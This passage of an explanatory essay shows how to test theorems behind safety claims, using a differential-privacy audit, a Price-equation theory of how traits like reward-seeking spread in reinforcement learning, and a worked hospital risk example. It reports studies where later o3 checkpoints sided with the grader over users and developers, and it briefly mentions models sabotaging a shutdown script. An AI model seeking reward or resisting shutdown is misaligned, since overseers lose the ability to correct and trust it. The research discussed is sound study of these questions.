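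In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues used this idea to audit the published code of a new method for training on private data. The method's claimed privacy guarantee on images of handwritten digits was ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001. They trained 100,000 models on the original data and 100,000 on the same data plus one image, then used each model's loss on that image to guess whether the image had been in its training set.

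| | Models trained without the image | Models trained with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Times the attacker guessed "present" | 174 | 4,922 |
| Most the claimed guarantee would allow, given the 174 | | about 216 |

The limit of 216 is 174 multiplied by e^0.21 (about 1.23), plus one for δ. The count exceeded this limit by more than chance could explain, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded with 99.99999999% confidence that the code did not satisfy the claimed guarantee. The true ε had to be at least 2.79, so the extra image could make some outcomes about 16 times as likely, whereas the claim allowed a factor of about 1.2.

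The experiment did not require finding the mistake, which could have been in the proof or in the program. Formally verifying only the proof would have missed a mistake in the program. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, found the fault in *Privacy for Free* by reading its argument.

An audit can only refute a guarantee. If the attacker had guessed "present" equally often in both groups, the result would have fit perfect privacy, but also a leak that a better attack would find. A clean audit is reassuring only to the extent that the attack could have detected a leak large enough to matter.

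### A theory of how traits spread in training

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* shows how to apply these checks to a very new theory. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published it on 3 December 2026. They ask why some traits of a model, such as a habit of thinking about how its answers will be graded, become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses the training pressures behind such changes as quantities. They hope measurements will give researchers a shared way to test the verbal arguments that dominate the discussion.

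Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified the framework empirically across several training set-ups and models. They say that the research agenda and the broader judgments about AI risk are those of the Apollo Research authors, and not necessarily those of the other authors or their institutions.

A decomposition splits a change into parts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a related paper from November, uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. Suppose 20% of a model's answers mention the grader, and these answers score 0.9 on average while the others score 0.6. The average score is then 0.66. If one training step makes each answer more likely in proportion to its score, the share that mention the grader becomes 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.66, or 27.3%. The Price equation gives the same rise of 7.3 percentage points as

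change in trait = covariance of trait and score / average score

which is 0.048 / 0.66. The trait has spread although nobody rewarded it, because it happened to accompany good answers.

*Trait Hitchhiking* tests this in a very small artificial policy with a fixed list of possible actions, where every quantity can be calculated exactly. Traits became more common when they went along with reward and rarer when they went against it, and the equation tracked both changes closely. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the full Price equation is an algebraic identity that holds for any process that changes a population's average. The paper also runs harder tests on small language models, where the researchers have to estimate the terms from samples.

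The same distinction applies to Trait Selection Decomposition. Splitting up a change after it has happened shows that the parts add up to the whole change. A developer who wants to prevent a trait needs to predict it in advance. To show that the theory can do this, researchers have to measure the parts early in training and use them to forecast a later stage or a different run.

The framework does make a falsifiable prediction. With total compute fixed, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments (training tasks, each with its own scoring), such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post on the same question, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model. A simpler calculation with made-up numbers shows the main idea.

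Suppose a developer divides 100 units of training equally among several environments. Each unit of training in one environment improves a task-specific trick by 3 points in that environment and nowhere else. It also improves reward-seeking by 1 point in that environment and by 0.1 points in every other environment.

| Number of environments | Improvement in the trick, per environment | Improvement in reward-seeking, per environment |
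|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 |
| 21 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 100 | 3 | 10.9 |

The trick is well ahead with one environment but behind with a hundred. If it carried over to other environments at the same rate relative to its own gains, it would stay three times ahead for any number of environments. The conclusion of this calculation depends entirely on transfer, the extent to which practice in one environment helps in another. In *Physics of RL*, the habit of thinking about reward can also spread on its own. There the prediction holds if thinking about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills.

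*Physics of RL* calls its other assumptions strong and unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt at a task is either reward-seeking or not, that transfer from different environments adds up, and that getting better at a task directly does not help a model that reasons about reward. It advises against taking the details too seriously and proposes experiments to test them. Researchers would build small language models in which they can set the advantage of reward-seeking and measure its transfer, then check whether training follows the predicted curves.

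Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes real models seek reward. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a way to measure this. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and used artificial documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

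This was one person's course project, and a different model may have had different training. Neither result refutes the framework, which concerns the conditions under which a trait spreads. But because the theory can explain both results afterwards, neither gives it much support. A useful test would be to measure transfer and the variety of training in both runs, then predict which model should become more reward-seeking before checking.

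### A procedure for safety claims

A safety researcher who meets a theorem in an argument can take these four steps.

1. **State which decision depends on the theorem.** Write down what someone would do differently if the theorem did not exist. If the answer is nothing, there is no need to go on.
2. **Find the assumption whose failure would reverse the decision.** Suppose each assumption false in turn and make the decision again. Include the unwritten ones, such as that the code does what the proof describes.
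3. **Look for a measurement of that assumption.** It should come from the system in question or one close to it, and someone should repeat it when the system changes.
4. **Treat an unmeasured assumption as an open risk.** Record it with the decision, and name who will measure it or what will limit the damage if it fails.

For the four cases, the first three steps might give the following.

| Theorem or theory | Decision | Critical assumption | Measurement |
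|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies tend to seek power | Whether to add safeguards beyond an off switch | Trained systems pursue long-run reward, with goals like most reward functions | None that covers trained systems in general, but experiments can test shutdown behaviour directly |
| Learning human-like AI is intractable | Whether to postpone preparing for human-level AI | Human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest data an efficient process can generate | None, and the success of language models counts against it |
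| Differential privacy of the audited method | Whether to release a model trained on personal data | The code protects each example as the proof requires | An audit, which showed that it does not |
| More varied training favours reward-seeking | Whether to change the mix of training tasks | Reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills | *Physics of RL* describes experiments that would measure both |

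The second step can give different answers for different theorems. The case for postponing preparations loses its main support if the intractability result fails. But even if the power-seeking theorem doesn't cover a system, there may be good reasons for extra safeguards, such as the experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script. A safeguard that is easy to add may be worth having either way, in which case the theorem matters less to the decision than its prominence in the debate suggests.

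A made-up example shows what the fourth step changes. Suppose a hospital wants to release a model trained on patients' records. If the privacy guarantee holds, the chance that somebody extracts a record within a year is 0.1%. If the code is faulty, the chance is 20%. The hospital is 90% sure that the code is right, but nobody has audited it. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the 0.1% that the theorem seems to guarantee. An audit that raised the hospital's confidence to 99% would reduce the chance to about 0.3%. About two-thirds of the remaining risk would still come from possible faults in the code, and a tighter proof would not reduce that part.
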